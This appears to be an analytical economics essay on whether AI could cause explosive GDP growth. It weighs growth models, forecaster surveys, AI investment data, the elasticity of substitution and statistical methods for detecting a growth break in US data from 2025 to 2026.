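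People who expect an explosion can answer that the permanent model is less simple than it looks. Growth was far below 2 percent for most of history, so the model has to assume one break in the past and no others after it. Davidson's feedback loop between output and ideas would explain the ancient acceleration, the modern steadiness and an AI-driven explosion with a single mechanism. That is an advantage if the mechanism is right, but the early data behind it are poor.

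The sceptic can also point to earlier predictions of rupture. Von Foerster's curve had world population reaching infinity in 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Hanson's hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004, and investors in the late 1990s buried far more optical fibre than customers turned out to need. These failures can justify lowering w, because they bear on how far to trust people who predict ruptures. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the predictions extended a curve rather than relying on an argument about machines that could do most jobs. Forecasters have also failed in the other direction, as Adam Smith did when he expected Britain to follow the Dutch path.

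### The argument from ignorance

According to what Davidson calls the "ignorance story", growth has risen a great deal over history and nobody understands very well why, so nobody should rule out another rise. He considers 120 years of steady growth too little evidence to rule one out. He also says that the standard models for projecting output to 2100, most of which use only data from after 1900, are suitable for forecasting a century like the last one but not for estimating the chance that this century will be different.

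This is a convincing argument against a probability of zero, but it doesn't supply a particular number because, as the tables above show, ignorance about percentage points and ignorance about ratios lead to completely different forecasts. Ignorance gives no reason to rule out stagnation either.

Davidson estimates a probability of about 30 percent that growth of world output will exceed 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. Laplace's rule gives a similar figure, 33 percent, but the agreement is mostly luck. Davidson weighed growth models against a long list of objections, which moved him away from expecting an explosion and towards the ignorance story. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 50 percent by 2050, and 80 percent by 2100, for AI that drives growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. Davidson began his report partly to check whether economic forecasting gave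 good grounds to dismiss such figures, and concluded that it did not.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

In a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, each estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI comes to automate the vast majority of tasks. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. He put the chance at 65 percent. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability on growth near the low end of the definition.

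Both figures are conditional on the automation, so they correspond to w. Besiroglu also thought it about 80 percent likely that such AI would arrive this century, so his unconditional figure is about 0.65 × 0.8 = 52 percent. Multiplying Clancy's figure by the same 80 percent would give 8 to 16 percent.

Clancy accepted that growth has accelerated before, but doubted that economic models work so far outside the experience they were built to explain. Economists simplify, and a simplification that does no harm at 2 percent growth might matter a lot at 20 percent. He also thought an explosion depended on too many uncertain conditions all being met, such as whether AI can replace slow experiments with simulations and whether governments will loosen regulations. If five such conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17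 percent. They probably aren't independent, since very capable AI would help with several of them, which is roughly what Besiroglu replied.

By the end, Besiroglu considered anything between 25 and 75 percent reasonable, and Clancy's estimate was still outside that range. Although they had agreed about the American record from the start, they disagreed about whether machines that do cognitive work belong in the same category as the earlier machines that produced that record.

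### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast growth both overall and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

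The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 percent. If it occurred, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent interval of 1.0 to 7.0 percent. The AI experts' median was 5.3 percent, and no group's forecast was close to 30 percent.

The design is in practice a mixture formula. For growth up to 2030, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one, with probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. The weighted average is 2.47 percent, close to their overall forecast of 2.5. If they had expected 10 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the average would have been 3.4.

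The economists disagreed much more about what AI would do to growth (w and f_AI in the mixture) than about how fast AI would improve (a). The working paper version of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* attributes 0.3 percent of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement about the pace of AI and 16 percent to disagreement about growth within a scenario. Most of the rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty. Some of the disagreement within a scenario may be misunderstanding, since two people can read the same scenario and imagine different machines. But when a separate expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities in February 2026, its growth forecasts were hardly different.

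This survey is not independent of the 2 percent trend. Several economists explained their answers by pointing out that no developed country had ever sustained double-digit growth, and the survey's designers suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data they were shown. The 14 percent also refers only to AI in 2030 and leaves out the chance that equally capable systems arrive in 2035 or 2040.

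### What AI investment implies

Companies that build data centres have money at stake, so their spending may be more revealing than survey answers. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) tried to work out how much more productive AI must become to justify that spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter expect $1,090 billion in 2027.

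The calculation assumes that this investment just breaks even and that firms want capital in proportion to productivity. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so investment of $155 billion was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. Total investment from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion. The required rise in productivity is then

(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 covers the larger stock plus three years of replacing worn-out equipment. A boom of this size makes the AI sector 2.7 times as productive. Since the sector starts at about 3 percent of the economy, this adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030.

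Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030. One more boom would bring the addition to GDP to 20 percent, and two more would bring it to 58 percent, or about 8 percentage points of extra growth a year over seven years. Their model gives two more booms a probability of 25 percent, which is 0.5 × 0.5. The investment figures determine the size of a boom but not the chance of another, and Wachter and Wachter chose 0.5 because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

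For the years after 2030 they do infer a hazard rate, from share prices. In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500 was 1.06 percent. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Booms that multiply productivity by 2.7 would produce that growth on average if the probability of one were 0.07/1.7, or about 4 percent, each year.

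That is double the upper bound from the American record, but the two rates describe different events. A boom here is a jump in one sector's productivity, which raises national growth sharply only once that sector is large. The estimate also attributes all expected dividend growth to AI. Allowing 2 percentage points for ordinary growth cuts the rate to about 3 percent a year. Accounting for share buybacks, which let dividends per share grow faster than total profits, would lower it further.

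Wachter and Wachter stress that their method measures the boom managers believe in, and that managers can be wrong together, as they were about fibre. Firms may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the same market. But treating each company as the sole survivor still gives a factor of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the spending. The spending could still be a bubble, and Wachter and Wachter write that if the profits never come, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

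## Why growth has been steady, and whether automation would change the causes

The counts of past breaks leave out what economists know about the causes of 2 percent growth, and a trend is a good guide only while its causes last. Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticized the forecasting models that governments then used. In the 1960s, for instance, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but only because workers and firms did not expect much inflation. Some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating more inflation. Once workers and firms came to expect higher inflation, wages rose to match, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. The earlier statistics were accurate, but they described how people behaved under the old policy.

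Growth of 2 percent a year results from what people do, including how long they stay in school, how many of them do research and how much work they hand to machines. Lucas argued that past statistical patterns can fail when a change in policy leads people to behave differently, and the same argument applies to a change in technology such as AI. It also applies to the curves used to predict explosive growth. Kremer's rule that world population grows faster as it gets larger failed once parents stopped having more children as they got richer.

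A sceptic can answer that the American trend has continued through two world wars, new tax systems and several industrial upheavals, so it is more trustworthy than a pattern that has never been tested by a change in conditions. This argument is good if the causes of growth stayed roughly the same, but much weaker if they kept changing and the changes happened to add up to 2 percent.

### Steady growth from changing causes

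In 1940 fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school, and by 1993 more than 80 percent had. The share of American workers doing research and development (R&D) tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75 percent. Nearly every theory of growth implies that such changes raise income, so the growth rate should have risen, either temporarily or permanently, but it stayed steady.

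Charles Jones explains steady growth as a series of temporary boosts that can look like a permanent trend. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) gives the example of a country that invests a slightly larger share of its income every year. Its growth can settle at a constant rate that is faster than it can sustain, and it slows down only when the share stops rising, as it must before reaching 100 percent. Until then, its growth looks the same on a graph as growth that can continue indefinitely.

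Jones divided the growth of American output per hour from 1950 to 1993 into its sources. He assumed that ideas from any of the five largest research countries (the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain) benefit all of them.

| Source | Contribution to growth, points a year | Can it last indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Rising share of workers in research, five countries | 0.97 | No |
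| Rising schooling, from about 8.5 to 12.5 years | 0.63 | No |
| Growth of the workforce in the five countries | 0.32 | While population grows |
| Capital and the division of labour | 0.08 | No |
| Total | 2.00 | |

If schooling and the research share stopped rising, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 percent a year. An earlier version of the paper was titled "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth".

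The split depends on how much productivity eventually rises when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent, which Jones could not observe directly. He used 0.27 percent because that makes the parts add up to the total. At 0.05 percent, the bottom of the range he considered plausible, more than half of growth is unexplained. The official count may also exaggerate the increase in researchers, because research has become more formal. But even if the research share grew only half as fast as in the official figures, research and schooling would together account for 75 percent of growth instead of 80.

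The slowdown also may not come soon. At the post-war pace of 3.6 percent a year, the research share would take about 70 years to rise from 0.75 percent to 10 percent. Jones's accounting therefore doesn't show when the trend will end, but it undermines the idea that 2 percent is a fixed growth rate that new technologies have repeatedly failed to change.

Jones's figures also imply that each researcher's contribution to growth fell steeply. The number of researchers in the five countries grew by 4.8 percent a year, so there were eight times as many in 1993 as in 1950. Productivity growth did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. Each researcher in 1993 therefore contributed about an eighth as much to the growth rate as one in 1950, a halving every 14 years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found the same pattern in individual fields. Doubling the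 density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Companies kept Moore's law steady by spending more and more on research.

### The idea production function

Economists describe this process with an equation of the same form as the one Kremer used for world population:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^θ

A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's discoveries. The exponent θ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

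As in Kremer's example, growth is constant only if λ × (growth of R) = θ × (growth of A). Writing r for λ/θ,

growth of A = r × growth of R

Jones set this r at 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it is about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and Erdil and Besiroglu use that estimate.

If researchers are all human and make up a fixed share of the population, R grows as fast as the population. With r = 0.32 and λ = 1, population growth of 1 percent a year produces technology growth of about 0.3 percent a year. If the population stops growing, technology growth of 2 percent a year falls to 1 percent after 16 years and to half a percent after 48.

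Suppose that AI supplies the research labour and that society spends a fixed share of output on it, so that R doubles whenever output doubles. Let output be A × K^β, where K is capital, including any machines that do people's work, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. A doubling of output pays for twice as much capital, which multiplies output by 2^β, and for twice as much research, which eventually multiplies it by 2^r. Together they multiply output by 2^(β + r). If β + r is above 1, each doubling of output leads to more than another doubling, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, each round of growth is smaller than the last.

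| Who does the work | β | r, if research grows with output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do research and production | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| AI does research, people do production | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| AI and robots do both, but land and minerals matter | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| AI and robots do both, and nothing else is scarce | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

The first two values of β are capital's usual share of income, and the 0.9 is only an illustration. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth requires the sum to exceed 1, so β must be above 0.68. At the bottom of Jones's range for r, β would have to be at least 0.95, and a modest dependence on land or minerals would prevent an explosion.

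The second row matters because many AI researchers expect machines to be able to do research long before they can do physical work such as plumbing. On these numbers, automated research alone does not cause a runaway explosion. It could still raise growth a lot for a while, since AI research labour may become cheaper and so grow much faster than output. A hundredfold increase in R would eventually make technology 100^0.32, or about 4.4, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

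### The case that growth stays steady

If ideas get harder to find, growth tends to decline unless something offsets the effect. In the talk version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones suggests that electricity, engines and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. AI would then be the latest great idea to keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. His 1995 tests left open this kind of offsetting, and the GDP record can't confirm it.

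Jones also argues that weak links limit output because nothing else can substitute for them. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because cold rubber seals leaked, and the quality of its other parts could not prevent it. Similarly, a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

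Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily buyers and producers can replace one thing with another. If σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on something as it gets cheaper. In the standard formula, if machines supply unlimited amounts of a share s of all inputs and the remaining inputs stay the same, GDP is multiplied by

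(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. An elasticity of 0.2 reproduces this figure. With s = 0.5, the first bracket equals 2, the exponent is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 2^0.25 = 1.19. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, about the size of change that Jones's 1995 tests would usually have missed.

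This result is very sensitive to the elasticity. The table applies the formula to three values.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour (50% of inputs) | Share of inputs machines must supply to raise GDP tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 190% | 78% |

Jones's slides give a 2 percent gain from infinite software, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so the two illustrations seem to use different elasticities. If both used 0.5, replacing all cognitive labour would double GDP.

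The formula also leaves the displaced workers out of the economy. If they could move into the remaining work and were as useful there as the inputs already in place, those inputs would double. That would double output on top of the 19 percent gain, for a total gain of 138 percent. This is an upper limit, because an accountant can't immediately do an electrician's job well and the remaining inputs include buildings and equipment. Still, the 19 percent figure depends on what happens to the half of the economy's inputs that AI replaces.

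Jones is also one of the economists behind the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which include much larger effects. In the extreme case, growth is 15 percent with almost half of cognitive work automated. Two years at that rate add 32 percent to output, more than the illustration allows for all cognitive work, so other inputs in the scenario must expand or substitute more easily. Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026 while on leave from Stanford, according to the author note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his article.

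### Why GDP weights shift towards what stays expensive

Statisticians calculate GDP growth by averaging the growth of all products, weighting each by its share of spending. They update the weights regularly, so a product that becomes very cheap counts for less in the total even as its output grows rapidly.

Suppose an economy initially spends half its income on software and half on nursing care, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Software output doubles every year, while the amount of care stays constant.

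| Year | Software output | Software's share of spending | GDP | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.1% |

The price of software relative to care falls by three-quarters each time software output doubles, so people spend less and less on software. After ten years almost all spending goes to care, and GDP growth is close to zero, the growth rate of care. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a similar example with think-pieces and buildings, in which a hundredfold increase in writing speed only doubles the size of the economy.

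Farming and computing both followed this pattern. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* shows that information technology's share of American value added stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent after 1985, even as computers became widespread. Benjamin Jones, quoted in *on not feeling the agi*, describes an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine in 2018. Productivity gains like this made corn far cheaper but had a modest effect on GDP.

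The same mechanism may explain why growth stayed so steady through 200 years of automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny. Each newly automated task moves work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, which raises growth. But the tasks that machines already do make up a shrinking share of GDP, which lowers growth. The two effects can roughly cancel for a long time, until few tasks remain for people to do.

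*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of automation to American data and finds that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), automation accounts for about half of past growth. If AI merely continues the historical pattern, output in 2040 would be only 4 percent above the old trend. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in that case the growth explosion would become detectable some time after 2100.

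In a second simulation, machines improve at every task as quickly as computer chips have under Moore's law, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The weak links remain, but machines take them over much sooner. Jones's view that growth could explode "but slowly" therefore depends partly on how fast he expects automation to be. He points out that self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop after the American military's desert race of 2005.

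### Five conditions for rapid growth

Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. They show that an ordinary textbook model produces an explosion once machines can replace workers, because capital then no longer runs into a shortage of labour. Their doubts concern the conditions, and they list five that must all hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
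2. People continue to spend heavily on what machines produce. That rules out important jobs too messy to automate, services that people value because a human provides them, and scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates R&D, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition is the weights problem again. It fails if things machines can't supply take up a growing share of spending, and the first condition then has to hold almost completely to compensate.

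Demand gets less attention than it deserves. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) argues that economists nearly always study how AI could raise productivity and rarely ask what people would want the extra output for. Investment matters just as much, since someone has to pay for the machines. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth is 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds to automation.

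Cyber incidents belong on the list because breaking a single weak link can be enough to cause a disaster. The gains from AI arrive slowly, since most links have to improve before output rises much. Jones thinks the risks may therefore come before the gains.

The fifth condition is not strictly necessary. In one version of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, described below, growth passes 30 percent even though technology never improves. Failing one condition also wouldn't necessarily return growth to 2 percent, and Moll and Imas's own baseline is 4 to 5 percent. Their list is a stronger argument against double-digit growth within 15 years than for a continuation of the historical trend.

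### The case for acceleration

In Erdil and Besiroglu's version without technical progress, output depends only on labour and capital. Today a country can't invest its way to a larger workforce. If AI systems could do everything workers do, it could, by building more of them. Growth would then depend on how much of its income the country saves and how much each AI worker costs. With labour earning 70 percent of income, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

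cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

They estimate the cost from a common guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At the prices they used, a dollar's worth of hardware performs 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so the hardware costs $15,000 per worker. At that cost, the savings rate has to be at least 20 percent, which Western countries have reached in the past.

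The calculation assumes software as efficient as a brain, and AI workers as productive as the average American in every job, including physical ones. If robots are expensive, the relevant cost is much more than $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and slow-to-build capital as possible bottlenecks, but complain that sceptics rarely say how tightly these would limit growth. This complaint is fair for much of the literature, though Jones and Tonetti now partly answer it with simulations.

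Epoch AI built a larger model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), partly to include such bottlenecks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Modeled growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

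GATE includes weak links, but not very weak ones. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of 1/1.65 = 0.61, the last row of the elasticity table above. In the simple formula, unlimited machine labour for 30 percent of inputs then raises output by 73 percent. If displaced workers fill the remaining jobs as productively as the people already there, the gain is about 150 percent. Reaching even the smaller gain within three years requires growth of 20 percent a year, while the same gain over 30 years adds only about 1.8 points a year to growth.

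The results on both sides therefore depend mainly on how completely and how quickly machines take over human tasks, including physical ones. The elasticity determines how much partial automation raises GDP. At an elasticity of 0.2, GDP rises by only 78 percent when machines do 90 percent of the work. If machines do all of it, the elasticity no longer matters, because no human task is left to limit output.

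By default, GATE has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and they do not defend the model's figures as forecasts. GATE also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 65 times what the five largest American spenders invested that year. Potlogea and Ho suggest that companies may be investing too little, but concede that investors may see obstacles that the model omits. Omitted obstacles seem more likely to explain most of the gap, since a modest error about the cost of robots or the speed of adoption would change the best level of investment enormously. Potlogea and Ho still find it hard to justify great confidence either that an explosion is impossible or that it is certain.

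Jones and Tonetti used past data to help estimate the elasticity, but for a fixed set of tasks and over decades when each new machine did a few things well. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the fixed set and traces the disagreement to how general-purpose AI will be. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, because it expects automation to come sooner. Data from 1870 to 2020 can't settle the disagreement, because no machine in that period could learn most new jobs as readily as a person can.

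## How quickly GDP data would reveal a new regime

If machines begin to learn most jobs as readily as people do, GDP statistics will eventually show it. How long that takes depends mainly on how much growth changes. A jump from 2 to 10 percent growth would be clear within about a year, but a rise from 2 to 3 percent could take a generation to distinguish from random variation.

### The arithmetic of waiting

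Suppose yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, as it has since the war, and that one day the average rises by δ points. After n years, the average of the new growth rates has a standard error of 2.4/√n. The rise reaches two standard errors, roughly the usual 5 percent standard, when

δ = 2 × 2.4/√n, which gives n = (4.8/δ)²

Detecting one extra point of growth takes 23 years, two points about 6 years, and eight points about four months. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the increase, so detecting an extra half point takes four times as long as a full point, or 92 years. The wait is shorter when growth is less volatile. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an extra point would take 9 years instead of 23.

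These waits are too short. After n years, the chance of passing the threshold is only 50 percent, because random variation is as likely to lower average growth as to raise it. An 80 percent chance of detection takes about twice as long, 46 years for one extra point of growth and 12 years for two. The formula also treats the old average as known. When that average is estimated from 78 years of post-war data, the wait for one extra point rises from 23 years to 33, though the wait for two points hardly changes.

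It leaves out three other things:

- Serial correlation. A good year tends to follow a good year, so each new year supplies less fresh information. If a quarter of any deviation carries over, as Jones estimated for 1880–1987, the variance of a long average is 1.25/0.75 = 1.67 times as large, and 23 years becomes 38.
- The date of the break. The formula assumes that the analyst knows when to start counting. As in Jones's search for a break, an unknown date calls for a higher threshold.
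- Revisions. Statisticians keep changing the figures for years after they first publish them.

### Watching for a break as the data arrive

To allow for serial correlation, analysts can replace the 2.4 with the long-run standard deviation from Müller and Watson's intervals. The post-war value is 2.6, which means it would take 27 years to detect a one-percentage-point rise in growth.

When the date of a break is unknown, statisticians use sequential monitoring, which checks each new observation against a threshold that accounts for repeated testing. A common version keeps a running total. To detect a rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent, the analyst subtracts the midpoint, 3 percent, from each year's growth and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, so that earlier years of ordinary growth can't cancel out a recent acceleration. The analyst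 declares a break when the total passes about 8 percentage points, a threshold that produces roughly one false alarm a century.

The table compares average waits, in years, for the simple formula and two monitors. In each row, both monitors are tuned to the size of rise in that row. The figures assume that growth is independent from year to year.

| Rise in average growth | Two standard errors, date known | Monitor, one false alarm per 100 years | Monitor, one false alarm per 500 years |
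|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 23 | 18 | 33 |
| 2 points | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 points | 2.6 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 points | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The first monitor appears to detect a one-point rise sooner than the simple formula implies only because its false alarm rate is higher. Over 18 years without a break, it has about a one in six chance of giving a false alarm.

A growth explosion might also arrive as a gradual acceleration. An analyst can look for this by using the Dickey-Fuller test to check whether ρ, the coefficient on last year's output, is above 1 instead of below it. Peter Phillips and other econometricians developed a version for finding bubbles in share prices. It repeats the test over many windows of data, keeps the largest statistic, and dates the start to the first year in which the statistic passes its threshold. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the start date in advance, and the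 lagged growth rates in the regression account for the serial correlation.

The test can miss a slow acceleration for decades because of noise in the data. If growth starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, the excess reaches two standard errors in the fourth year, when growth is 6 percent. If growth instead follows a smooth hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, also starting from 2 percent, the excess takes 44 years to reach two standard errors. Growth by then would be nearly 4 percent.

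### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes several estimates of American GDP for each quarter. It first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, then raised this to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The table gives annualised growth in total GDP. The 2025 figures come from Brown's chart of BEA data in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), and those for early 2026 come from BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

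| Quarter | Latest estimate | Earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.1% | |
| Second, 2025 | 4.0% | |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.2% | 1.4%, then 0.7% |
| First, 2026 | 2.5% | |
| Second, 2026 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Third, 2026 | 4.3% | 3.4% |

Growth was also strong in the third quarter of 2025, which is missing from the table, since Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, called the 3.4 percent figure for 2026 the fastest in a year. Output therefore grew by about 2 percent over 2025. Over the four quarters to September 2026 it grew by 2.3 percent, and by a little less per person.

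The most recent year is on the old trend, and both years would have lowered the running total in the monitor above. If quarters were independent, a yearly standard deviation of 2.4 points would mean 4.8 points for a single quarter at an annual rate. One quarter of 4.3 percent growth would then be less than half a standard deviation above the 2.5 percent that forecasters expect. If growth stayed at 4.3 percent, the excess would reach two standard errors in about 2033. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) gave a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter, which would be a slowdown.

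Revisions add to the uncertainty. BEA first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 percent, then cut it to 0.7 (BEA 2026), and the current figure is 0.2. According to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the September update opened every quarter since the start of 2021 to revision. A change of 0.9 points in one quarter's annual rate is only about 0.2 percent of GDP, far too little to hide an explosion. But a one-point rise in growth is only 0.25 percent of GDP per quarter, so revisions of this size can easily create or erase the appearance of such a rise.

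### Investment in data centres

AI can raise GDP growth through data centre construction or through higher productivity. The first effect lasts only while construction keeps increasing. If spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it adds up to a percentage point to growth that year, but if it then stays at 2 percent, it adds nothing further. For several years, a building boom could therefore look like the start of a new regime.

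Much of the spending also goes abroad. GDP measures domestic production, so an imported server is counted in investment and then subtracted as an import. A data centre that costs $100 million and contains $60 million of imported equipment adds $40 million to GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) documents that American investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. It found that the boom gave demand an outsized lift but contributed less to GDP growth after imported hardware was subtracted.

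*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates AI investment's net contribution to GDP growth by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computers and adjusting for trade. The contribution was meaningful from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026 but varied a lot, because surges in imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the year to September 2026. That would be more than half of all growth, and it is probably too high unless it excludes imported chips.

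The same problem affects final sales to private domestic purchasers, a popular measure of underlying demand, which grew 5.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026. It includes spending on imported chips but leaves out trade, so the imports are not subtracted. Investment in computers rose at a 37.4 percent rate in the first estimate for that quarter, and Rainey noted that chip imports weighed on growth. GDP is a better measure for detecting an AI boom in production, as is gross domestic income, which measures the same output from the income side and grew 4.4 percent.

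Data centres also add to GDP after they are built, by selling computing services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that, at current prices and usage, the services from new centres could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did.

### Productivity so far

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reports that labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at a 4.9 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.6 percent. Productivity rose 2.4 percent over the year, revised up from 2.1 percent in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Hours worked rose only 0.2 percent, so productivity accounted for nearly all of the year's growth in business output.

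Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The 0.8-point increase is hard to distinguish from noise. Even if the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth were only 1.5 points, a rise that size would take 14 years to reach two standard errors, and fewer than seven have passed.

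*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. Its effects on the labour market also appear small and somewhat mixed. BLS figures support the point about timing, because productivity grew at nearly the same pace in the latest year as on average since 2019, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. They expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually, so their finding for 2026 is little guide to 2036.

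Evidence from individual industries is more mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Soto and colleagues compared broader groups of industries by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services as well as information, had the fastest productivity growth, but every group's trend had stayed fairly consistent over time. These findings can both be true because the information sector is small. If a sector producing 5 percent of output grows 5 percentage points faster than before, it adds only a quarter of a point to total growth.

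In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives perceived productivity gains, but measured gains lagged behind. Their optimism may be premature, or the measurements may miss some of the gains.

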